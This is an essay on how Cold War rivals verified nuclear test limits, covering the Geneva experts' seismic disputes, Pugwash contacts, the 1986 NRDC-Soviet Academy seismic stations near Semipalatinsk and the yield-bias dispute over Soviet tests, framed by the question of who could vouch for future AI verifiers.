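# Scientist-to-scientist trust in nuclear verification, and who could vouch for AI verifiers

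## How rivals checked nuclear promises before 1985, and what a scientist could vouch for

Verification means checking whether a state keeps an agreement, by measurement, inspection or records. In nuclear arms control, a government has to decide whether to believe claims about an enemy that it cannot check directly, such as the size of an underground explosion. Several times since the 1980s, hostile governments have acted on what a few scientists from the other side measured or saw. These scientists were American seismologists near the Soviet test site in 1986, staff of the American and Russian weapons laboratories in the 1990s, and American visitors to North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site in the 2000s. Such scientists vouch for a fact by staking their professional names on a statement that others cannot fully check. If rival states ever use an AI system to check an agreement between them,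 someone will have to vouch for the system too.

### Looking in from outside

Cold War governments mostly checked each other's nuclear promises from a distance. They used what diplomats called "national technical means," surveillance that needs no access to the other country's territory. Satellites photographed missile silos and test ranges, and seismometers recorded the waves that underground explosions send through the Earth. The fastest of these, the P-wave, travels through the deep interior much as sound travels through air. An analyst can locate the source from the P-wave's arrival times at enough stations. The signal's strength gives the magnitude, on a logarithmic scale, which the analyst uses to estimate the yield, the energy released in kilotons of TNT.

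Earthquakes also make P-waves, and Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a history of the early test ban talks, count about ten earthquakes a day whose waves are comparable to those from a 1.7-kiloton explosion. An analyst therefore has to detect an event and then identify it, and distance makes both harder. In March 1962, American and British specialists estimated that Western stations outside the Soviet Union could detect Soviet events down to about magnitude 4.75, while a proposed network with posts inside the country would reach 3.75 (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, 1962). One unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in the size of the recorded wave.

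Outside monitoring got much better. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, who took part in many of the later exchanges, gives an example in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013). In 1979, an array of seismometers in Norway registered 500 tons of chemical explosive going off at the Soviet test site, 4,000 kilometres away, during a magnitude-5.8 earthquake in the Pacific. But even a very good array cannot show what is inside a tunnel or a warhead. To find out, the inspecting side has to send people or instruments onto the territory of the host, the state whose site or object is being inspected.

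Moscow long regarded inspections as spying. In the mid-1950s Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on tests first and controls afterwards, because they believed inspections without a treaty would only help American intelligence. Washington wanted controls first, because a closed society could test in secret and pull ahead. The Soviet suspicion had some basis, since American U-2 spy planes flew over the country until Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. That same month, as Richards and Zavales recount, Secretary of State Christian Herter learned of a Pentagon-sponsored study that put the cost of 21 monitoring posts in the Soviet Union at $1–5 billion. The planners had assumed that Americans would build large airfields there and hire icebreakers to deliver supplies. Officials dropped the study within weeks, but its plans would probably have reinforced Soviet suspicions.

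### What belief in a report rests on

If a scientist does gain access and reports a finding, others can believe it because they trust the scientist's competence and honesty. They can also rely on the instrument and the data, which other specialists can examine without knowing the scientist. However honest the scientist and however good the detector, the finding always depends on which site the host chooses to show, on which day, and which rooms it opens.

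These supports can fail separately. When Soviet delegates suggested in 1958 that existing earthquake stations were enough to monitor a test ban, Western experts answered that at most stations someone could swap a few wires and reverse the recorded direction of the ground's first movement. At the time, that direction was the only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. The objection was about who had physical access to the equipment and did not depend on a low opinion of Soviet seismologists.

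### Geneva, 1958: an agreement that lasted four months

That exchange took place at the Conference of Experts in Geneva, where scientists from four Western and four Eastern bloc countries met in July and August 1958 to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. Radioactive fallout had made a ban popular. President Eisenhower wanted the technical questions settled before any political talks. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought a ban was a political matter in which experts could not help much, but he agreed to the meeting. Richards and Zavales note that the two governments never agreed on its purpose. The Soviet side saw it as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the American side wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

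The experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American Rainier test of September 1957. Their method for identifying explosions relied on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, while an earthquake makes it first move down at some stations. The Soviet delegation leader, the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, proposed 100 to 110 control posts worldwide. Two young American physicists calculated that detecting and identifying 90 percent of events of one kiloton and above would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British team, found a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, plus ten ships, to identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons and above. Inspectors would have to investigate the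 remaining events, which the Soviet side put at 20 a year and the American side at 100. The experts left open whether a suspicious event would trigger an inspection automatically or only after a vote that any member could veto.

Still, they signed a common report on 21 August, and diplomats used it as the basis for negotiations that began in October. That same month the United States carried out more underground tests, the Hardtack II series. On 5 January 1959 the chief American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that, judging by the new data, the Geneva network would work only down to about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year could not be distinguished from a five-kiloton explosion. The experts had estimated 20 to 100.

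Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, then raised a more serious problem. He argued that a tester could muffle a bomb by setting it off in a very large cavern. If the cavern is big enough, the surrounding rock flexes and springs back instead of being crushed, and much less energy goes into seismic waves. Latter estimated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so in theory a 300-kiloton bomb could pass for a one-kiloton one. A government panel thought a tenfold reduction was more realistic. Building the cavern would also be very difficult. By 1965 the United States had spent over $3.2 million on a cavern for a test shot of only 100 tons and had not begun to dig it. But in 1959 nobody could rule the method out.

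Scientists from both sides met again that November to resolve the dispute, and the records of their meetings are probably the best evidence of what personal standing could achieve between Cold War rivals. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth went through the verbatim transcripts for *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998). The delegates fought over the American seismograph, which did not quite match the specification agreed in 1958. The Americans replied that no existing instrument matched it exactly, including the Soviet ones. Soviet seismologists threw out readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves, while the Americans insisted on using every reading. For one test of about 20 kilotons, the Americans calculated a magnitude of 4.8 and the Soviets 5.1.

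From there the two sides drew different lines relating magnitude M to yield Y in kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The lines cross at about 45 kilotons, so for large explosions it hardly matters which one is right. At one kiloton they are more than half a magnitude apart, which matters because small earthquakes are far more common than big ones. On the American line, about 25,000 earthquakes a year would exceed a one-kiloton explosion, while the final Soviet figure was 3,000. Whether a ban looked very hard or fairly easy to police therefore depended on how one treated a few dozen readings.

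Hans Bethe's character made little difference in the dispute over the cavern theory, where a scientist's character should have counted most. Bethe was one of the most respected physicists of the time and an outspoken supporter of a test ban, so by presenting the theory he was in effect testifying against his own cause. But he presented it alongside Latter, who opposed a ban, and Fedorov attacked Latter's motives and asked why such a man had come at all. Richards and Zavales say that the Soviet delegates eventually accepted the theory as valid on paper but denied that it would work in practice, while Barth says they dismissed it as speculation. The talks ended without agreement, and Barth found that every scientist's position had matched his nationality. He found no evidence that either government had told its scientists to bend the data, and they seem to have believed what they were saying.

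Some of them were still badly wrong. Richards and Zavales compare Romney's 1959 testimony with what seismologists later learned. Romney thought 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, but by the early 1970s the number had turned out to be about zero. He was a competent specialist, and there is no reason to think he was dishonest. But he was extrapolating from a handful of explosions, and a scientist's reputation cannot make up for data that do not exist yet.

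The opposite mistake, rejecting a claim that was correct or very nearly so, happened too. In March 1960 Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported that the waves were as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Latter refused to accept this because the Soviets had "not given any confirmatory details". But rock carries seismic waves better in some regions than in others, and Richards and Zavales would expect a magnitude of about 4.5 from both explosions. American seismologists first saw clear signs of this difference in December 1961, from a test of their own in New Mexico. They might have learned of it sooner if the Soviets had included data with their claim.

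The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the parties could not agree on them, and it contained no verification provisions. During the final talks in Moscow, the American side tried to arrange for Frank Press, its only seismologist, to meet Soviet colleagues. The hosts said that all of them were out of town or otherwise unavailable.

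### Pugwash and the argument over missile defence

By then scientists had another way to meet. In 1944 Niels Bohr had suggested to President Roosevelt that personal connections between scientists of different nations might serve as a first, unofficial contact about the bomb. Winston Churchill's reaction was that Bohr ought to be confined (quoted in von Hippel, *Not just Oppenheimer*, 2024). The idea came back in 1955 with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, in which eleven prominent intellectuals called for scientists to confer on the danger of nuclear war. In July 1957 twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, stress that the scientists came as individuals and not as delegates of their governments. Specialists now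 use the term "track two", or unofficial dialogue, for talks between people who do not represent their governments but can reach them.

The contacts were unofficial to varying degrees. Moscow chose its participants and tried to steer what they said. Washington also interfered. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, mention that the State Department at one point forbade some government advisers to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

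Scientists' ideas did reach governments. At the 1962 conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes", that could operate on Soviet soil without resident foreigners. Verification would then have depended more on instruments and less on people. The Soviet government took up the proposal within months and offered three sites. The Americans thought seven might be enough, but they also wanted eight to ten on-site inspections a year. Khrushchev would allow only two or three, and the talks stopped in January 1963.

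Pugwash's most famous claim to success concerns missile defence. American scientists had come to think that interceptors against nuclear missiles would make both countries less safe. The cheapest answer to a defence is more warheads, so each side would build more. In a crisis, a defended country would also be tempted to strike first, because its interceptors would then have to stop only the missiles that survived. Murray Gell-Mann, later a Nobel laureate in physics, and two colleagues who had worked in the US government gave the Soviet delegation a paper along these lines in early 1964. In *Meeting Millionshchikov*, recorded in 1997, Gell-Mann described the reply he got over breakfast from Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Millionshchikov said that Bohr had once called craziness a requirement for a correct theory, and that this paper amply qualified.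 He asked how a government could tell its people that it would not defend them.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences to two sites in each country. Von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics* (1989), writes that Millionshchikov and the fusion physicist Lev Artsimovich helped persuade the Soviet government to accept limits after the 1964 conversations.

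The most careful assessment of the evidence is *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a 2022 case study that relies heavily on archival work by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. The evidence that the Americans changed some Soviet scientists' minds looks solid. Two Americans who knew the head of the Soviet delegation found him much more sympathetic by the end of 1964 than he had been before, and credited the informal meetings in between. It is much less certain that the scientists then changed their leaders' minds. They had access to the leaders, but hardly any record survives of what they told Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues. Soviet leaders could also hear the argument from American officials, as when the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, raised it with the Soviet premier at their 1967 summit. Or the leaders may have concluded that the interceptors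 would never work, in which case they lost nothing by giving them up. The case study rates that explanation about as likely as the one in which the scientists were decisive.

In 1972 Millionshchikov drafted a report to his Academy crediting the treaty to these informal discussions. But Evangelista and colleagues describe the report as an attempt to justify continued government support, so he had reason to overstate the discussions' importance. Pugwash also credited itself, writing in its July 1964 newsletter that it had "little doubt" its discussions inspired a Soviet disarmament proposal of 1962. On the American side, the treaty owed a good deal to suburban homeowners who objected to nuclear-armed interceptors near their houses. Congress turned sceptical, and the Nixon administration decided to trade the system away while it still had bargaining value.

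Even on the most generous reading, the 1964 talks differed in kind from verification. Gell-Mann and his colleagues presented an argument that a Soviet physicist could check alone, so they were not asking anyone to believe a hidden fact. Soviet physicists gave them a hearing, and perhaps a second and third, because they trusted them. But that trust did not have to replace evidence that only one side had, as it would have in the seismic dispute of 1959.

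### The academies and the working seismologists

Contacts widened over the next two decades among scientists who ranked well below academy vice presidents. A 1958 exchange agreement had started sending small numbers of scientists each way, and in the 1970s American and Soviet earth scientists worked together on climate and earthquake prediction, often in the field. Amramina (2021) interviewed dozens of them for *A Common Language of the Earth*. Many Americans considered the projects a highlight of their careers, while Soviet participants remembered more strain, including having to deal carefully with the KGB. Still, scientists from the two countries who could read each other's seismograms had also shared meals and tents.

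The last of the main channels opened in June 1981, when relations were bad and getting worse. The Committee on International Security and Arms Control, set up by the US National Academy of Sciences and first led by Caltech's president, Marvin Goldberger, began meeting regularly with a counterpart group from the Soviet Academy. The committee was closer to government than Pugwash, since one of its purposes was to advise Washington on openings for arms control. In early 1983 the American physicist Richard Garwin used these meetings to discuss a ban on anti-satellite weapons with Evgeny Velikhov, who had succeeded Millionshchikov at the Soviet Academy. That August Moscow announced that it would stop testing such weapons. Von Hippel believes the discussions helped bring this about, though he was close to the people involved and the Soviet leadership's reasoning is again missing from the record.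 Velikhov was already advising Mikhail Gorbachev, which his American colleagues did not yet know, and within three years he would help bring American seismometers to the edge of the Soviet test site.

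## American seismometers near the Soviet test site, 1985–1988

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and his first step on nuclear arms was to stop testing from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing. He said the halt would end with the year unless the United States joined it. The Reagan administration wanted to keep developing new weapons and did not intend to join. Its officials suggested that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and could easily pause. They also suggested, as von Hippel and Kurokawa recount in *Citizen Scientist* (2019), that Moscow might be cheating with small explosions at its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

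Velikhov thought foreigners should come and check. In October 1985, at a Copenhagen conference marking the centenary of Bohr's birth, he proposed a non-governmental laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, funded by people worried about nuclear war. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026), by von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran. The project did turn out to need permission. Von Hippel, who was at the conference, promised to look for Western groups that might take up the offer.

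He found three. One was Jack Evernden, a senior seismologist at the US Geological Survey. Another was Parliamentarians for Global Action, an association of legislators, which commissioned Charles Archambeau, a seismologist at the University of Colorado, to design a monitoring network. The third was Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group best known for suing the government.

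### How an environmentalist got a hearing

Cochran was an odd candidate because he knew no seismology and hardly any Soviet scientists, and he had spent most of his first ten years at NRDC, from 1973, fighting the use of plutonium as reactor fuel. When he turned to nuclear weapons after Reagan took office, he assumed that nobody would listen to an environmentalist on the subject, so he set out to get credentials, as he describes in Columbia University's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026). He and the military analyst William Arkin started the *Nuclear Weapons Databook*, a series of reference books that set out everything publicly known about the American arsenal without offering opinions. The Ford Foundation funded the work. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser who had also run the foundation, praised the first volume in the *New York Times Book Review*, and more money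 followed.

The books also gave him the idea for the stations. He and his colleagues were trying to count secret American tests, and he realised that seismometers just outside the Nevada Test Site would pick up even the small ones. But he doubted that anyone would fund a project to monitor only American tests. A colleague suggested monitoring tests in the Soviet Union too.

In January 1986 Cochran drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev, asking each to let private scientists set up stations around his country's test site. A reporter he knew arranged a lunch with Vitaly Churkin, a young diplomat at the Soviet embassy who later became Russia's ambassador to the United Nations. Churkin insisted that the letters also call on the United States to join the moratorium. That demand would have made a technical proposal read like an endorsement of Soviet policy, and the plan collapsed.

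Cochran then phoned Jeremy Stone to ask how to talk to Soviet scientists. Stone ran the Federation of American Scientists, a small group working on arms control that had been exchanging visits with Velikhov's circle since 1983. He invited Cochran to a meeting with a Soviet delegation in Virginia, where Cochran presented his plan. The head of the delegation, Andrei Kokoshin, liked it. Von Hippel, the federation's chairman, also attended and was about to leave for Moscow. When he arrived at Velikhov's office in April, Velikhov asked whether he had any ideas. Von Hippel told him about the groups he had found, and Velikhov said to invite them all.

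The participants are not sure whose idea the stations were. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), von Hippel wonders whether Kokoshin had passed Cochran's proposal on to Velikhov. That is unlikely, because Velikhov made his offer in Copenhagen three months before Cochran drafted his letters. Velikhov and Cochran probably arrived at the idea separately. American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash had already proposed automatic stations on Soviet soil in 1962.

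### Getting permission, more or less

NRDC's chairman, the New York lawyer Adrian DeWind, worried about how the administration would react. He knew the deputy secretary of state, John Whitehead, so before the trip he and Cochran briefed Whitehead and the veteran arms negotiator Paul Nitze. Whitehead replied with a short letter asking them to keep American policy in mind. He neither endorsed the project nor told them not to go, and they took this as permission to proceed.

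The workshop took place in Moscow in late May 1986, less than a month after the Chernobyl accident. Velikhov had just returned from the burning reactor, where he had received a large dose of radiation. Two of the three candidates to do the monitoring soon dropped out. The parliamentarians could not monitor a moratorium that the United States had not joined, and the administration would not let the Geological Survey take part. NRDC was a less obvious choice and had no seismologists. It got the job partly because it did not answer to a government, and its chairman was at the workshop and able to sign an agreement.

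Velikhov sent the Americans to Leningrad for a couple of days while he tried to persuade his own officials. When they returned, he said he had to meet some Bulgarians that afternoon and asked them to draft an agreement with his staff for him to sign at seven that evening. He and DeWind signed it on 28 May. Under the agreement, NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences would place three seismic stations around each country's main test site and run them jointly. DeWind later went to the *New York Times* bureau in Moscow to publicize it.

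It is unclear how much authority Velikhov had when he signed. Less than a year later, Cochran told American physicists in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) that Velikhov had government approval for the basic idea by 28 May. In 2026, Cochran told Columbia University that Velikhov had invited the Americans before he had all the permissions he needed, and never got them. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who was at the workshop, says in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that Velikhov signed without clearance from Gorbachev or the Politburo, the top decision-making body of the Communist Party. The 1987 account is much closer to the events, but Velikhov was still in office then and the project depended on him, so Cochran had good reason to be discreet.

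Velikhov wanted the Americans back within about a month. NRDC raised roughly $1 million in three weeks, mainly from foundations. Its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first-year cost at $2.4 million. NRDC got an export licence for the equipment in little more than a week, helped by DeWind's connections in the administration. Cochran turned for the science to Archambeau, who had also come to the workshop. Archambeau persuaded two well-known seismologists at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, Jonathan Berger and James Brune, to equip and send a team.

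Cochran had no reputation in seismology, so he relied on the reputations of seismologists, who did not necessarily share his politics. One of the Scripps recruits told the *Los Angeles Times*, in *Seismology Experts*, that he had no "political ax to grind", wanted to keep his distance from NRDC's views, and strongly suspected that the Soviets had motives other than science. An undecided member of Congress would probably have found him a more convincing witness than a committed supporter of a test ban.

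The team reached Moscow at the beginning of July with 20 tons of equipment. Velikhov was in hospital, and officials told the Americans that they did not have permission to travel to the test site area after all. Cochran negotiated a compromise with Vladimir Keilis-Borok, a geophysicist at the Academy. Cochran and Velikhov then signed a memorandum agreeing that recording nuclear tests was "not necessary to the success of the joint research". Although the project was about detecting nuclear tests, this concession made no practical difference that summer because the Soviet Union was not testing. It also allowed Soviet officials to assure their superiors that nobody was coming to measure Soviet bombs.

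On 9 July 1986 the Americans and their Soviet colleagues set up the first station at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometres from the test site. The same day, the party leadership approved the project in a CPSU Central Committee resolution, *On building seismic stations* (1986). It put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and told the Foreign Ministry to inform Washington that the Soviet government supported the scientists' agreement. It also ordered an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and television footage from one of the stations. The permissions thus came six weeks after the agreement was signed, when the seismometers were already on site, so Cochran's later claim that they never came is too strong.

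The leadership was acting on a memo of 25 June from a group that included the defence minister and the head of the ministry that built Soviet nuclear weapons. According to Amramina and Pilipenko's Russian-language history, *The Soviet–American Project to Monitor Underground Nuclear Tests* (2018), both ministries opposed agreements with the Americans on monitoring tests. Within a month of the signing, their heads had evidently agreed to go along with it, either by choice or under orders.

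Velikhov told von Hippel that Politburo hardliners had objected so strongly that Gorbachev, speaking to Velikhov alone afterwards, suggested calling the project off. Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The conversation may have taken place in the first days of July, when the Americans were in Moscow but had not yet unpacked. The story comes only from Velikhov and flatters him, but the documents support its main point that he committed his government first and got formal approval later. He could hardly have taken that risk without his access to Gorbachev.

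### Switched off for the tests

By the end of August the joint teams had stations running at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu. They started with portable instruments on the surface. Soviet crews then drilled holes up to 100 metres deep in the granite to get away from surface noise, and in early 1987 the teams began installing more sensitive seismometers. Two Americans at a time worked there alongside the Soviet seismologists. The first recordings showed earthquakes but no nuclear tests. The team brought them to a scientists' meeting in Moscow that July, where von Hippel explained to Gorbachev how to tell a small explosion from an earthquake.

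Gorbachev had meanwhile extended the moratorium several times. After an American test in early February 1987, he said he no longer felt bound by it. Later that month, a few days before the first Soviet explosion, Soviet authorities ordered the Americans to turn off their equipment for at least three days, as the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* reported in *Soviets to resume N-testing* (1987).

The shutdowns then became routine. Before each test a military official flew to every station, where the staff switched off the instruments and sealed them under an agreed procedure. An official came back the day after the test to let them restart, but getting the crews back to the sites took much longer. Cochran reported in April that the stations had been down about half the time since the first explosion on 26 February. The stations around Semipalatinsk therefore did not run during Soviet nuclear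 tests, and under the July 1986 memorandum NRDC had little ground for complaint.

The Soviet side argued that the project was meant to check a test ban, which did not require measuring actual tests. Cochran largely agreed. He wanted to show that seismologists could detect secret tests, and these were no longer secret because the Soviets, who had never before announced their tests, now had to tell NRDC about each one in advance. This is a fair argument about a future treaty, under which no test would be legal and the host would have no excuse to switch anything off. It is weaker for the stations as they operated in the spring of 1987. If the host can shut inspectors out for days at a time, they cannot vouch for what happens on those days.

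The two organisations compromised in June 1987. NRDC would set up five stations more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site, where it could record Soviet nuclear explosions (*Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data*, Physics Today, 1987). Four of the five were working by September 1988. Meanwhile, the nearer stations had recorded American tests in Nevada, and these recordings proved useful in the dispute over the size of Soviet explosions.

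### Richard Perle and the visas

The agreement also entitled Soviet seismologists to work around the Nevada Test Site, and the Reagan administration had a say in that part. The project's main opponent in Washington was Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense well known for resisting arms control agreements with Moscow. Paine remembers Perle angrily asking him, during a break in a hearing, whether American scientists were really running around the Soviet Union without his knowledge, and Paine said they were.

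Perle argued that Moscow could not be trusted to keep its existing agreements. He said there was "significant evidence" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Seismology, Schmeizology* (2007)) that Soviet tests had broken the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The two countries had signed the treaty in 1974, but the Senate had not ratified it. The administration wanted better verification of that treaty before it would discuss a complete ban. It favoured CORRTEX, an American method that finds an explosion's yield from the speed of the shock wave along a cable buried nearby. In the spring of 1986 Reagan had invited Soviet experts to Nevada to see it, but Moscow had not accepted.

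In September 1986 NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to choose sites for the Nevada stations. The administration did nothing about their visas until the planned departure date had passed. It then said they could see the proposed sites only if they first went to the test site and watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX. The Soviet government refused. It considered CORRTEX impractical for checking on a rival, and it did not want to reopen a treaty that both countries had already signed. The seismologists were also the wrong people to judge CORRTEX, which was outside their field.

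So in November the Soviet seismologists came to California for a week and used slides, rock samples and geological maps to choose three sites they had never seen. When NRDC invited three of them back in February 1987 for two months of work, the administration set the same visa conditions. Velikhov tried to get round the problem by organising a workshop on yield measurement in Moscow that month, with Soviet papers on CORRTEX. He invited experts from the American weapons laboratories, but none came. Perle resigned in March, but the conditions stayed. According to Russian Peace and Democracy's *Tom Cochran (NRDC), 1995*, NRDC threatened to sue, Congress changed the law slightly, and the administration gave in. The Soviet seismologists got to Nevada in 1988.

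Cochran complained in 1987 that American scientists had more freedom to work in the Soviet Union than their Soviet colleagues had in the United States. He was right about travel, although the Americans in Kazakhstan could not enter the test site, and an officer would come to have their instruments sealed. The US administration was divided. NRDC reported quiet help from people inside the executive branch, and the Commerce Department had let the seismometers leave the country.

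Better data probably would not have won over Perle and his allies. The administration said a complete ban was not worth discussing as long as American security depended on nuclear weapons, and that position did not depend on whether the seismic data from Kazakhstan were reliable. Perle's colleague Frank Gaffney was candid about the tactics in a 1988 article, writing that the more time went into yield measurement, the easier it would be to "stave off" demands for a complete ban. Cochran quotes the article in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (1990).

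### What happened in Congress

The stations made more of an impression on the House of Representatives. Paine worked for Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and they had drafted an amendment to cut off funding for American tests above one kiloton for a year, provided the Soviet Union kept up its moratorium. Even supporters of a test ban expected it to fail. After Cochran returned from Kazakhstan, Paine arranged for him to brief a few undecided moderate Democrats. Cochran says the briefing changed their position. On 8 August 1986, Paine set up a display about the stations in the lobby that members crossed on their way to vote, and Markey held up the first seismogram on the floor. The amendment passed. NRDC noted that the House had never before adopted a binding halt to nuclear testing.

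Hardly anyone in the chamber could have read that seismogram, and the method behind it was not new. Seismologists from the project told Amramina and Pilipenko in interviews that specialists had already known most of what it found. The recording was news because it came from Kazakhstan. Since the 1950s, the standard American objection had been that Moscow would never allow enough monitoring on its own soil, and now it had allowed some without asking for anything in return. NRDC reported that Les Aspin and other moderates saw this as a possible change in Soviet attitudes. If so, their conclusion was more about Gorbachev than about Berger's instruments or Cochran's word. Cochran and the seismologists mattered because they had been there and could say that the access was real.

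But in October, just before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, the House dropped the provision in negotiations with the Senate. Paine then went to work for Senator Edward Kennedy and spent two years trying, without success, to get a similar measure through the Senate. He says the effort still forced the administration to accept new talks. In September 1987 the two governments announced that they would negotiate in stages, beginning with verification of the existing treaties and ending, at some unspecified point, with a halt to all tests. Physics Today suggested that the project may have helped bring about these talks, "for better or worse". Paine considered the early stages obstacles that the administration had put in the way of a ban.

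The stations did better than the amendment. In April 1988 the US government began paying for the network through a university consortium and the Geological Survey. The administration had kept the Survey out two years earlier. According to Cochran's 1995 account, officials did not want to look as if they were taking over NRDC's project, so they had new instruments placed right beside the old ones, and the same Scripps team ran them.

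A law to stop American testing did not come until October 1992, when President George H. W. Bush signed a spending bill to which Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell had attached it. The law permitted up to 15 more tests, for safety and reliability, before the end of September 1996, and none after that unless another country tested. The Clinton administration decided it did not need the 15 tests. *An appreciation*, an obituary of Velikhov by von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), traces a line from the seismometers to this law and on to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996.

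The claim that the stations influenced the House vote is fairly convincing. The House voted within a month of the first recording, on an amendment that few people had expected to pass. But the evidence that the stations swung moderate votes comes almost entirely from the people who did the lobbying. The project's effect in Moscow is harder to judge. Gorbachev was under pressure to resume testing by the spring of 1986, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, and he held out until the following February. The stations may have helped him hold out, or he may have had his own reasons.

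The link to 1992 is weaker still, because by then the Soviet Union had dissolved and the Semipalatinsk test site had closed. Cochran gave most of the credit for the closure to a protest movement in Kazakhstan led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov. NRDC had worked with the movement but had not started it.

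## The dispute over the size of Soviet tests and how measurements settled it

Perle's charge that Soviet tests had broken the 150-kiloton limit depended on how American analysts calculated a test's yield from the size of seismic waves that had travelled thousands of kilometres. Their formula was based mostly on tests in Nevada, and by the early 1970s Defense Department studies had shown that it overestimated the yields of Soviet tests.

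The limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty had little to do with what seismologists could measure. Van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that President Nixon first proposed 100 kilotons at the Moscow summit of 1974, but his defense secretary insisted on at least 150, which hardly constrained American weapons designers. The negotiators foresaw trouble over measurement, so a protocol required each side to reveal the yields of two tests for every geologically distinct part of its test sites. The other side could then adjust its formula for estimating yields. This exchange was to follow ratification, but Washington did not ratify the treaty, and the exchange did not take place until June 1988.

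Both governments said they would respect the limit from 1976. The Air Force office that monitors foreign tests soon reported Soviet explosions well above it, and the Carter administration complained privately to Moscow, which rejected the complaint. The Reagan administration then publicly and repeatedly accused the Soviets of "likely" violations. People who believed the charge put the largest tests at between 260 and 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*. Two Columbia University seismologists, Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes, calculated that the same tests were all close to 150 kilotons.

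There was some reason for suspicion. In the years after 1976, the magnitude of the largest Soviet tests rose from about 5.8 to 6.2, which means their yield roughly tripled. If the earlier tests were already at the limit, the later ones were far over it.

### Hot rock under Nevada

An analyst averages the P-wave magnitudes (mb) from many stations and converts the result into a yield. The equation resembles the lines that the two sides drew in 1959, with one term added:

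magnitude = A + B log(yield) + bias correction

The yield is in kilotons and the logarithm is to base ten. Seismologists find A and B by fitting a line to explosions whose yields they know. The US government used tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and it classified its values for A and B. The bias correction accounts for the rock under some test sites carrying seismic waves better than the rock under others.

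Nevada is geologically young, and the rock deep beneath its test site is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten. That rock absorbs much of a P-wave's energy on the way down. The rock under the Kazakh site is old, cold and solid and absorbs less, so an explosion there looks bigger from a distance than one of the same size in Nevada.

The Americans had seen this happen in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton test called Longshot on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. They knew the bomb's actual yield, so the formula had to be wrong for Alaska.

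The same mistake with a Soviet test is easy to work out. For the part of the Kazakh site where the largest tests took place, Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, found this line:

magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 log(yield)

The 4.48 includes a bias of 0.35 relative to Nevada. A test of exactly 150 kilotons would therefore have a magnitude of 6.2, about the same as the big Soviet tests. An analyst who leaves out the correction overestimates the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.79), or about 2.8, and mistakes a legal 150-kiloton test for one of about 416 kilotons.

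In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel conceded that the formula needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested because it wanted to be sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. The government settled on 0.2, according to Evernden and Marsh (1987) in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*. (Evernden was the Geological Survey seismologist who had hoped to help monitor the moratorium.) If the true bias is 0.35, a 150-kiloton test would still be estimated at about 232 kilotons after a correction of 0.2. This caution makes it less likely that a violation will go undetected, but it also makes some permitted tests look like violations.

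The Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's technical research office, examined the question in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). One way to find the bias is to compare P-waves with waves that travel along the Earth's surface and so largely miss the hot rock. By that comparison, the two countries' test sites differed by 0.3 to 0.4 of a magnitude, and the office used 0.35 in its published yield calculations. Across that range, the uncorrected formula puts a 150-kiloton Kazakh test at 360 to 480 kilotons, so the example does not depend on the exact value.

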